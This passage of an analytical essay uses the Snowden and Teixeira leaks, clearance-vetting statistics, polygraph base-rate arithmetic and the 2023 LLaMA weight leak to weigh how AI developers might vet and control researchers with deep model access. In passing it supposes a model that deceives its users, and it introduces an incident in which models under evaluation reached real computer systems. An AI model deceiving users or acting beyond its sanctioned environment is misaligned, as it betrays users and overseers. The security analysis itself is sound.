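NSA managers attributed the weaknesses in the agency's programme partly to urgency, telling the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had taken quick, reactive steps to limit the danger immediately and that the agency's work changes daily with world events. The auditors accepted that the situation was urgent but criticised the lack of a plan with ways to measure progress. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, after it had started making the changes. The auditors' criticism seems fair. Withdrawing privileges quickly was a reasonable response to a leak, but first recording who held them would have taken little effort.

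The staff time that a two-person rule requires is a more lasting difficulty, because the second person usually has to be another administrator to understand the work. If 100 administrators each spend a fifth of their time on tasks the rule covers, the rule requires the equivalent of 20 more full-time administrators. The NSA was trying to reduce its number of privileged users at the same time. A manager short of staff can cope by granting more people privileges or by letting the second person's check become a formality, and either choice weakens the reforms.

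The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 states that a different part of the agency had too few staff to consistently validate the settings of a system that selects surveillance collection sites in pairs, as they were supposed to. The report also mentions an audit of insider threats that found increased risks around the removal of classified material, but it withholds the details.

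Privileges also tend to accumulate because refusing a request delays someone's work that day, while granting it creates a small risk that will probably never materialise. Each approval can be reasonable and the total can still grow too large. A single purge does not change these incentives, and the NSA's number of privileged users climbed again after its purge. The auditors recommended that the agency periodically compare the number of privileged users with the number its work required.

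An AI developer could go further and make each researcher's privileges expire unless someone renews them. A few dozen outside researchers on one isolated system would also be far easier to count than the NSA's privileged users worldwide. The developer would still need some trusted staff to administer the controls.

### Disclosure on principle

Many people regard Snowden as a whistleblower, and a court later supported an important part of his case against the NSA. One of the programmes he exposed collected Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom but not what they said. In September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that this collection had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and was possibly unconstitutional (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*). The programme had ended in 2015 after Congress changed the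 law. The judges referred repeatedly to Snowden's role in revealing it, according to Law & Crime, but upheld the convictions of the four men who had appealed.

Leaders of both parties on the House committee reject the whistleblower label. Morning Consult's *Declassified Snowden Report Says Stolen Documents Endangered Americans* (2016) reports that Adam Schiff, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the review showed that Snowden was not a whistleblower. Part of the committee's argument is that the law protects people who report wrongdoing to authorised officials or to Congress, and Snowden went to the press. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he did. He also argues that reporting lawfully would have brought retaliation and that the law did not protect him as a contractor. The committee replies that the relevant 1998 statute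 covered contractors. It concedes that the statute did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but points to a Defense Department regulation that did.

Snowden's motive is a separate question from the legal definition. He describes his breaking point as March 2013, when the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, testified to Congress about surveillance. According to NSA records, he began mass downloading in July 2012, eight months earlier and less than three weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an angry email. The committee takes this as a sign of personal grievance. The dates undermine his account of the breaking point, but he could have formed his objections to surveillance earlier. One former co-worker remembered him saying, before he moved to Hawaii, that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another, in Hawaii, recalled that he had no qualms about the legality of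 the NSA's work. He may have acted out of both grievance and principle. The court's ruling on one programme does not justify taking every document he took.

Snowden may have acted on principle, which is a harder motive for vetting to detect. Screeners look for debts that could tempt a person, secrets that could expose them to blackmail, and signs of instability. Someone who believes that disclosure is right may have none of these. An interviewer could ask about beliefs instead, and might have learned that Snowden considered himself a privacy advocate. But many privacy advocates keep their employers' secrets, so rejecting all of them would exclude far more loyal staff than leakers.

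The same filter would be especially harmful in AI safety research. People who want to examine models for dangers often hold strong views about AI developers. A developer that admitted only researchers without such views would choose the evaluators least inclined to report a serious problem.

A researcher with deep access might defy the developer out of conviction. They might release the weights because they believe no company should control a powerful model alone. That could put a dangerous model permanently in anyone's hands. Or they might publish a finding the developer wanted to keep private, such as evidence that a model deceives its users. Publishing it might serve the public even if it broke a contract.

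A cap on outgoing data can obstruct the theft of model weights because the files are so large, but it is less effective against leaks of research findings, which a researcher can describe in a few pages.

A developer can also make a principled leak of findings less likely by agreeing beforehand what researchers may publish and which outside body will settle disputes. This only works if researchers trust the arrangement to protect them. The committee could list several official channels open to Snowden, but he did not trust them. Even a trusted channel would not satisfy someone who thinks the weights themselves should be public, so the developer has to prevent that person from obtaining them.

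## Jack Teixeira and the Discord leaks, 2023

Ten years after Snowden, Jack Teixeira, another young computer technician, leaked secrets from a classified network. This time, his superiors had already caught him reading and taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job, and had documented it months before he began posting photographs of secret documents.

Jack Teixeira enlisted in the Air National Guard, a reserve force of the US Air Force, in September 2019, the year he finished high school. He served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts, where he mainly maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other members of the wing used. He received a Top Secret clearance for this work in 2021. It gave him access to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods and is more tightly restricted than other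 classified information.

### The leak and the sentences

Teixeira posted the material on Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players. His group, Thug Shaker Central, had roughly two dozen members who shared jokes, talked about guns and followed the war in Ukraine, according to PBS's *Billing records from Discord server helped FBI identify suspect*. He ran the group's server and encouraged members to request information.

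At first Teixeira typed out what he had read. From about January 2023 he posted photographs of the documents, according to FBI agent Patrick Lueckenhoff's *Criminal Complaint* (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice dates the start of the leak to about January 2022 in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. In March 2023 Teixeira told the group he had decided to stop, so the leak lasted around 14 months.

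By then, at least one member had reposted a document elsewhere, and other documents had reached pro-Russian military bloggers, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). The New York Times reported the leak on 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira a week later. He had told friends to delete their messages, and his server had disappeared, but he could not retrieve the copies that strangers already held.

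Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. The government asked for nearly 17 years in prison, and in November a federal judge sentenced him to 15, followed by three years of supervised release. At a court-martial in March 2025 he also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. Military prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders as part of a plea deal, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. He received a dishonourable discharge and no further time in prison.

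Teixeira's motive seems to have been mostly social. Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, said Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet. CBS News reported that Teixeira gave a moral reason at his court-martial, saying his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life in a "money-grabbing war". His messages from the time fit Garland's account better. He told the group he had been happy to share "something that very few people in fact, get to see". Nobody has shown that he took money or worked for a foreign government, so the usual search for debts and foreign ties would have missed his motive.

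### What the clearance process could have known

In March 2018 Teixeira's high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school, and making racial threats. He said he had been referring to a video game, but other students disagreed. The local police denied his application for a firearms identification card that year because of those remarks. These facts come from the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), in which the U.S. Department of Justice argued for keeping him in jail before trial.

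The police therefore had a record, and had acted on it, about three years before Teixeira got his clearance. The prosecutors did not say whether the clearance investigators had seen it. In a December 2023 report on the unit, the Air Force inspector general listed factors that contributed to the leak. One was a failure to give the unit the results of the field investigation for Teixeira's clearance, although the people who approved him had them. This suggests that the investigators had found something a commander would have wanted to know.

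It is less clear that the school incident should have disqualified him from a clearance. Threatening talk at school might be a reason to keep someone away from weapons, but it is weak evidence of whether they will keep a secret. Prosecutors raised the incident in 2023 to show that he was physically dangerous, along with violent messages he had posted between November 2022 and March 2023. He posted those messages after the clearance decision, so investigators could not have considered them.

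Teixeira also successfully reapplied for a firearms card in 2020, citing his position of trust in the US government as a reason to believe him. An AI developer that admits researchers because a university or government has already approved them should find out what that approval involved.

### Need-to-know without a barrier

Officials may share classified information only with someone who is eligible for it and needs it for their work, as Lueckenhoff explained. Because of the second condition, known as the need-to-know rule, a clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything at that level. Teixeira's clearance made him eligible, but he did not need most of what he read for his work.

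The network checked whether Teixeira was cleared to see classified documents but left it largely to him to judge whether he needed them for his job. Beginning in about February 2022, he opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work and ran hundreds of keyword searches, many of them about Russia and Ukraine. In July 2022 he used his government computer to look up mass shootings, including those in Las Vegas and Uvalde. Repair work cannot explain opening hundreds of documents over 14 months, since a technician may need to open a file only occasionally to check that a repaired machine works.

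The inspector general also found that people in the unit treated access to a classified system as if it implied a need to know what was on it. Leaders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. But the briefings included more secret material than technicians needed, and they made it awkward to question a technician's interest in intelligence.

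Printing was just as loosely controlled. Nobody monitored print jobs, and the unit had no rules for printed material. The night shift worked with little supervision, and its members could be alone for hours in parts of the building. The inspector general concluded that anyone on the shift could have printed large numbers of documents without detection.

Teixeira carried information out in his head, in notes and on paper, so the limits on removable media that the NSA sought after Snowden would not have stopped him. Model weights are far too large to take out that way, but a method for bypassing a safety filter could fit on one sheet of paper.

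### Logs that only helped afterwards

The government recorded much of what Teixeira did, and Lueckenhoff used records from two agencies to justify the arrest. One agency had logs of certain documents he opened, which showed that he had opened a document about the war in February 2023, roughly a day before another member of his group reposted its contents. The other agency could monitor certain searches on its classified networks, and it found that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April, the day the story broke.

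The FBI interviewed a member of the chat group on 10 April and received billing details from the platform two days later. The logs were good evidence and supported what the FBI had learned from these sources, but they did not start the investigation that caught Teixeira. Nothing in the court filings suggests that anyone had acted on the logs during the previous 14 months.

Part of the reason may be that the logs belonged to agencies outside Teixeira's unit. It is hard to judge a list of opened documents without knowing the reader's job. Hundreds of reports on Ukraine would be a normal year's reading for an analyst but an obvious warning sign for someone who repairs workstations. The unit knew his job and the agencies had his reading history, but apparently nobody compared the two. A developer that logs researchers' use of a model would have the same difficulty unless the reviewer also had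 the agreed research plan.

### Three written warnings

Colleagues noticed Teixeira's behavior without using the logs. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. His superiors "admonished" him and told him to stop, according to court papers described in WBUR's *Mass. airman accused in leak case was previously caught accessing classified documents* (2023). Nobody established what was on the note or made sure he destroyed it. In October his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and concentrate on his job. In late January 2023 a colleague again saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. His superiors recorded all three incidents in memos, yet he still had his Top Secret clearance when the FBI arrested him, as VOA reported.

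The warnings may have made the leak worse. A member of the chat group told the FBI that Teixeira had begun to worry about being caught copying out text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. Other members told the Associated Press that he switched to photographs because he was annoyed that people were not taking him seriously. Both accounts could be true. If the first is, the reprimands led him to change methods but left him with the access to do so. The new method was more damaging because a photograph of a marked document is much harder to dismiss as fake than typed text.

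The inspector general's report explains why the memos did not stop the leak. Some people in Teixeira's unit and its leadership knew of as many as four separate incidents. Three of them knew more than the others and understood that they had to tell security officials, but they intentionally withheld the details, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of the three had come forward, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

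Defense Department policy already required these members of the unit to report, and they knew it. But nobody outside the unit would have noticed if they said nothing, and the memos stayed with the small group that had decided to handle the matter quietly. Writing an incident down can feel like dealing with it, especially when the writer likes the person concerned or expects an unpleasant inquiry. A duty to report is much more effective when the record automatically goes to someone who does not work with the person it describes.

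### Fifteen people disciplined

The inspector general found that Teixeira had acted alone, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. The Air Force nevertheless disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the intelligence wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led the intelligence group within it, received administrative action over the unit's culture and compliance with policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The Air Force also reassigned the group's mission to other organisations. It had not returned the mission eight months after Teixeira's arrest, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

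Punishing people who stay silent should make the next unit quicker to report. But because the memos were among the clearest proof that superiors had known about Teixeira, a cautious supervisor might decide it is safer to write nothing down. An organisation can reduce that temptation by treating a supervisor's responsibility as over once they promptly report a suspicion, even if it later proves right.

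### What the Pentagon changed

Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, ordered a 45-day review of security across the department soon after the arrest. Its findings, published in July 2023, identified no single point of failure. Austin told the department's branches to account for all their secure rooms and everyone with access to them, and to confirm that those people still needed access. Other measures included officers responsible for controlling Top Secret material, plans for equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms, and a joint office to oversee insider-threat work and user monitoring.

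These measures address some of the failures at Otis better than others. Device detectors would not have caught Teixeira, because he photographed the documents at home. Control of Top Secret documents is more relevant, since he had to get the papers out of the building first. The joint office could address the most important gap, the logs that nobody acted on, provided it can find out what each user's job requires and can suspend access quickly. The NSA did not finish its own reforms after Snowden, which is a reason for caution about these measures.

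### Was it a failure of ongoing vetting?

The case can also be read as a failure of vetting. Teixeira's colleagues had seen the warning signs, and a clearance is supposed to last only while its holder deserves it. If the three memos had reached the officials who review clearances, he would probably have lost his. At the court-martial, his defence lawyers blamed a toxic culture, poor training and a lack of supervision at the base, according to Newsday. They were asking for leniency and had reason to spread the blame, but the inspector general also found that supervision was lacking.

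This reading is right that the unit had what it needed to remove him. But doing so didn't require predicting what he might do later, because colleagues had seen him break a rule about classified information and then break it again. Evidence about his character was much harder to obtain or interpret. His violent messages were in a private chat group, and prosecutors, who had every reason to gather damaging material, listed no arrest or debt from his time in the Guard. So automated checks of criminal and financial records, the core of what the government calls continuous vetting, might well have found nothing.

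Even prompt reporting would have prevented only part of the harm. Teixeira began reading unrelated intelligence in about February 2022, and the first memo dates from September 2022. If the unit had cut off his access on the day of that memo, he would already have had about seven months to read and post. He would not have been able to collect the material he photographed from January 2023 onwards, which was a large part of the harm. Stopping the earlier leaks would have required a technical control, such as an account that let him repair workstations without letting him search the intelligence on them. That control would have worked from his first day and would not have depended on his colleagues noticing anything.

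An AI developer will sometimes have to grant access broad enough to misuse, because a researcher looking for dangerous behaviour cannot always say beforehand what access the search will require. In those cases, the developer can have access suspended automatically at the first recorded breach until someone outside the team has reviewed it. Some suspensions will interrupt honest work, since unusual activity is normal in safety research. If they last only a day or two and nobody is blamed, the disruption is tolerable, and colleagues who fear an overreaction have less reason to keep quiet.

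## How well vetting predicts who will misuse access

Ivins, Snowden and Teixeira all passed background checks before misusing their access, or allegedly misusing it in Ivins's case. These three cases don't show how often vetting fails, because millions of other people passed similar checks and most of them presumably did not misuse their access. Judging a vetting process also requires knowing how many would-be offenders it stops and how many honest people it rejects. The US government's records are a useful source of evidence because it vets more people than any AI developer is likely to and publishes some of the results.

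### What a clearance investigation examines

Everyone who works for the federal government is supposed to be loyal, reliable, trustworthy and of good conduct and character, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*. Investigators can't observe these qualities directly, so they look for evidence of them in records and in what other people say.

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the steps in vetting. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and may give fingerprints. The agency checks the applicant's credit, identity and citizenship and searches law enforcement databases. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know them. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the file against national guidelines.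 Some agencies also require a polygraph, medical or psychological examination.

On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had access. These figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances. A wider count that includes people eligible for sensitive posts was about 5.4 million in October 2022.

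Agencies refuse few of the people they vet. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, decided 836,461 cases in the 2021 financial year and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances (about 0.2%), according to the trade blog post *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. The cases were of several kinds, so this is not the refusal rate for new applicants. Financial problems featured in 378 of 486 denials to contractors in 2017, according to the same post.

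Vetting may focus mostly on debt partly because debt is easy to find in a database, but debt checks would not have identified Snowden or Teixeira.

### What the automated checks catch

Cleared staff used to face a new investigation every five to ten years. The government has replaced this with continuous vetting, which automatically checks seven kinds of information: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. When a check produces an alert, officials decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. They may help the person resolve the problem or, in some cases, suspend or revoke the clearance (DCSA, *Continuous Vetting*).

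In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025, the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, counted about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled in continuous vetting, or roughly 4.5 a year. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier than the old system for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones.

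DCSA ended most periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. By then continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted federal workforce, which includes many people without clearances. But the Performance Accountability Council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to the checks were late.

The number of alerts needing review has fluctuated widely. It rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 financial year to over 100,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones estimated from official charts that the number peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter and then dropped to about 50,000. But the backlog of alerts that needed a full investigation tripled in the spring of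 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

Officials learn something new from many alerts. During part of the 2021 financial year, DCSA received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 cleared contractors, mostly about crime and money. In 8,000 of these alerts, the contractors had not already reported the matter, though the rules required them to, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*.

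Finding these problems years earlier is an improvement. But an alert is only a reason to investigate further, and none of these figures shows how many alerts led to a spy or a leaker. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors' representatives have pressed DCSA for a breakdown of alerts by type.

In December 2022, Congress required measures of the quality of vetting, including continuous vetting. But GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that ODNI used its data to assess progress only on timeliness, and that 86% of the timeliness statistics the auditors checked were inaccurate.

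An AI developer could copy only part of this system. It can buy credit reports and search public records, but it has no general right to query the government's databases on terrorism or crime.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The clearance system does not publish how many offenders it catches, so the clearest evidence of how well screening can work comes from research on the polygraph, a machine that records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed this research, particularly as it applied to the Department of Energy's screening of its laboratory staff.

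The committee drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. The tests did much better than chance in these studies but were far from perfect. The committee expected them to do worse in routine screening, where the questions are broader. An employee knows whether they took a file home yesterday, but even an honest one may be unsure whether they have ever revealed anything classified to an unauthorised person.

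The committee then imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, higher than it thought real screening could achieve, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to clear most loyal employees.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
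| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The results are this bad mainly because spies are rare. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of a group of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. The base rate, which is the share of offenders in the group tested, affects the ratio of false alarms to correct ones far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

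The effect follows from Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, s the share of offenders the screen flags and f the share of honest people it flags. The chance that a flagged person is an offender is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When offenders are very rare, this is close to b × s/f. With the test set to catch most spies, s is 80% and f is 16%, so a person who fails is about five times as likely to be a spy as the average person tested. If one in a thousand people tested is a spy, about one in two hundred of those who fail is a spy.

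The National Research Council said any other technique of similar accuracy would have the same limits, and it found no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph. It also worried that trained spies could learn to control the responses the polygraph measures, which would make the test least effective on the most dangerous people. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, and that a failed test should lead to an investigation, never directly to a penalty. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme in light of these findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

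### A screen for 1,000 AI researchers

Suppose that 1,000 researchers apply for deep access to a model and that 2 of them would defect. Suppose also that the developer's screen catches 80% of defectors and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 defectors and about 100 honest researchers, and misses 0.4 defectors. If the developer rejects everyone flagged, it turns away about 62 honest researchers for each defector it stops.

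Although a flag is very weak evidence that any one person would defect, the same screen lowers the risk from the whole group. Among all applicants, 1 in 500 would defect, compared with about 1 in 2,250 among those who pass. If the developer has room for 200 researchers, screening cuts the expected number of defectors among them from 0.4 to 0.09.

These inputs are invented, and they probably make the screen more accurate than a real one would be. A flag raises the probability that someone is a defector eightfold, compared with fivefold in the polygraph example that the committee already considered optimistic.

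The number of would-be defectors among AI researchers is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants would defect instead of 2, the screen would flag about 114 people, including 16 of the defectors, and miss the other 4. The base rate also depends on the offence. The National Research Council thought that telling a partner something classified was probably much more common than espionage, and noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Similarly, researchers who talk too freely about unpublished results probably far outnumber those who would steal weights.

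The share of defectors that a screen catches is also unknown. It is very hard to measure, and a developer might never learn it, because measuring it would require a group of people already known to be future defectors. A developer can soon estimate the false alarm rate from its own records, because nearly all applicants are honest and so nearly all flags are false.

### Many people over many years

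After people have been given access, some fall into debt, quarrel with employers, change their politics or receive an offer from a competitor. The example leaves out these changes because it treats defectors as a fixed group whom a good enough screen could find at the start.

If the developer admits 200 researchers and each has a 0.1% chance of defecting in any year, the chance of at least one defection over five years (1,000 researcher-years) is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the five-year chance is still nearly 10%.

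To bring the risk of a defection below 5%, the developer would need researchers who each have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of defecting in a given year. It could not confirm that it had found them, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 60,000 researcher-years without a defection, or 300 years of a programme this size.

The yearly rate is as much a guess as the other inputs. The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that researchers defect independently of one another. A foreign intelligence service might recruit several people through one contact, or a scandal at the developer might anger many at once. Defections would then cluster. At the same average rate, the developer would be more likely to go five years without any, but a year with any defections would tend to have more of them.

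Continuous vetting addresses changes in people that an entry check cannot foresee. At the federal rate, a group of 200 researchers would produce about nine alerts a year, few enough for one or two staff to examine carefully. Over five years, the group would produce about 45 alerts and, on the assumptions above, one expected defection. Even if the defector triggered an alert, most of the other alerts would presumably concern ordinary debts and arrests, which make up most alerts in the federal system.

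### The case for vetting

Much of the distrust of vetting comes from famous failures, which are a badly biased sample because everyone who betrays a clearance has passed a clearance check, however good the check is. If ten developers each used the screen described above, they would face 20 would-be defectors in total and stop 16. Someone who studied only the 4 who got through would find that vetting had failed in every case. The other 16 would never stand trial or appear in an inspector general's report, and some would not know themselves what they would have done. People who never apply because they expect a check leave even less evidence.

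The sample is also biased in vetting's favour, because undiscovered spies look like loyal employees. Case histories therefore cannot show how well vetting works overall. They are much better evidence about particular lapses, such as an unlocked server rack or an investigator who never called a psychiatrist.

Some of the most useful checks involve little prediction. They establish facts, such as whether an applicant has given a false name, invented a degree, failed to disclose a job with a competitor or been convicted of stealing data. These checks are cheap, and an honest applicant can usually clear up a mistake with a document or a phone call.

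A flag is also more useful when it leads to a closer look instead of a rejection. Suppose the developer gives the 101 flagged applicants a second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it. This would leave about 10 honest people and 1.3 defectors under suspicion, raising the chance that a flagged person is a defector from about 1 in 63 to 1 in 9. However, the second check would also clear some defectors whom the first had caught.

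The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks in this way but found no serious study of it. Finding checks that are independent of each other is difficult. If two checks both flag people for foreign travel, for example, the second adds little to the first.

Vetting can also deter misuse. The committee thought polygraph screening probably deterred some violations, discouraged some risky people from applying and prompted some confessions. These benefits come from people's belief that the test works and are likely to be greater when staff do not know how strictly examiners apply it.

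Accountability deters people whether or not they believe lie detectors work. A researcher who signs an agreement under their own name, with an employer behind them, risks their career and perhaps prison, which is much more than an anonymous user with a stolen credit card risks. Deterrence has limits. Jack Teixeira must have known that leaking classified documents was a crime, and someone acting on principle may accept the punishment. But deterrence probably works on people who are merely tempted, and it requires little of the developer beyond confirming who its users are.

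These arguments strongly support checking the identity, employment and record of anyone with deep access. They give much weaker support to psychological or political screening, because a developer could not test how accurate its predictions were. The committee also warned that an organisation that trusts its screening may relax its other precautions. A developer that loosened its technical controls because it had vetted everyone could easily end up less safe than before.

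### Who a screen turns away

The 100 honest applicants whom the screen flags would come disproportionately from certain groups. Foreign nationals are one group at risk, because records abroad are harder to check and vetting treats foreign travel and contacts as possible warning signs. US clearances are also generally reserved for citizens, so a developer that required one would exclude most of the world's safety researchers regardless of their conduct.

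Vetting can also wrongly flag critics, because a developer can mistake their strong views for a motive to leak. Independent researchers may have no grievance, but they lack an employer to vouch for them, a security office and an institution that the developer could hold to a contract.

An overall false alarm rate can hide this unevenness. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are independent researchers, a screen could flag half of them and fewer than 6% of everyone else, and its overall rate would still be 10%. Physiological tests can also produce uneven errors. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the responses examiners expect from liars.

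The committee counted the loss of good staff as a threat to national security in itself, because a false alarm could remove essential people and the prospect of one could scare them off. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process. Unresolved alerts have also kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts, according to ExecutiveGov. In AI safety, vetting might turn away someone who would have noticed a dangerous flaw in a model.

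Slow vetting also excludes people. In spring 2026 DCSA took an average of 82 days to investigate someone for a high-risk post, against a goal of 45. Some outside evaluators have had far less time than that with a model. Developers can vet people this thoroughly only if they do it well before a model is ready, which favours established organisations over newcomers with good ideas.

Developers can reduce these harms without dropping the checks. Walsh and colleagues note that people refused a US government clearance may have a right to appeal. An AI developer could give its reasons for a refusal and let an outside body hear appeals. Appeals would matter most to the developer's critics. Under the screen described above, about 98 of every 100 refused applicants would be honest.

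## Approved outsiders and AI models: LLaMA, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber evaluations

AI developers screen outsiders too, usually with far less information than a clearance investigator has. At least three incidents since 2023 began with access that a developer had approved. Meta lost control of a model's weights, Anthropic apparently lost control of who could query one of its models, and OpenAI's models reached real computer systems while trusted evaluators were testing them.

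### How Meta chose its researchers

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that they matched or outperformed much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, which was holding back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Meta would therefore give researchers the weights.

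Meta decided each application for LLaMA separately. People in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and the licence allowed only noncommercial research. Approved applicants received a link to download the weights. After that, only the licence limited what they did. The model ran on their own computers, so Meta could not log queries, limit how much data left the machine or switch the model off.

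Nobody outside Meta seems to know how thoroughly it vetted researchers. The Decoder reported numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without much questioning, but these are hearsay. Two US senators later wrote that the company's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). But they were also asking Meta how it had vetted the researchers, so they were partly guessing too.

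### One week from approval to leak

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets people download files from one another, with no central server. The AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

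The leaker mistakenly included in the torrent the download link that Meta had sent them, and it still worked. Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who posts as shawwn (2023), found the link while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The link delivered the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take roughly 18 minutes to download at that speed.

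Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then took 90 minutes to put a full copy of the weights on a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to fetch them from there. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people used the script.

Meta quickly cancelled the link, the only distribution route it controlled, but this made almost no difference. Everyone who had finished downloading the torrent could share the files, so recalling the weights would have required finding and deleting every copy on computers around the world.

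On 20 March, Meta (2023) then sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove Presser's repository, which helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories. Removing Presser's repository made the weights a little harder to find but did not delete the copies people already had.

Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its records of the links it had sent. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. Without the link, tracing the leak would have been much harder. Di Ferrante's comparison suggests that Meta had not put a hidden mark in each recipient's copy, so every approved researcher would have been a suspect. Marking the copies might have deterred the leaker, but it would not have let Meta recover the weights after a leak.

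### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an interface or letting them run the model in a restricted environment that Meta provided.

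The letter's best question was the one about alternatives. Meta had said it wanted help with bias, toxicity and false statements. Researchers can measure all of these by prompting a model, and they can test many remedies by fine-tuning it through an interface. Meta would have had to pay for the servers, and an interface would not have suited some projects. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research that closed systems do not readily permit. But Meta could have started most applicants on an interface and given the weights only to the few who showed they needed them.

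Blumenthal and Hawley also wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. That seems right, since every recipient had a complete copy and any one of them could leak it. Their evidence of harm was weaker. They mentioned people using LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built from LLaMA that its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. But Meta had approved Stanford for access, according to VentureBeat, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak.

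Meta continued to defend the approach. Just after the leak, a spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices. When the senators' letter arrived, VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it and reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. Meta does not appear to have published a written reply.

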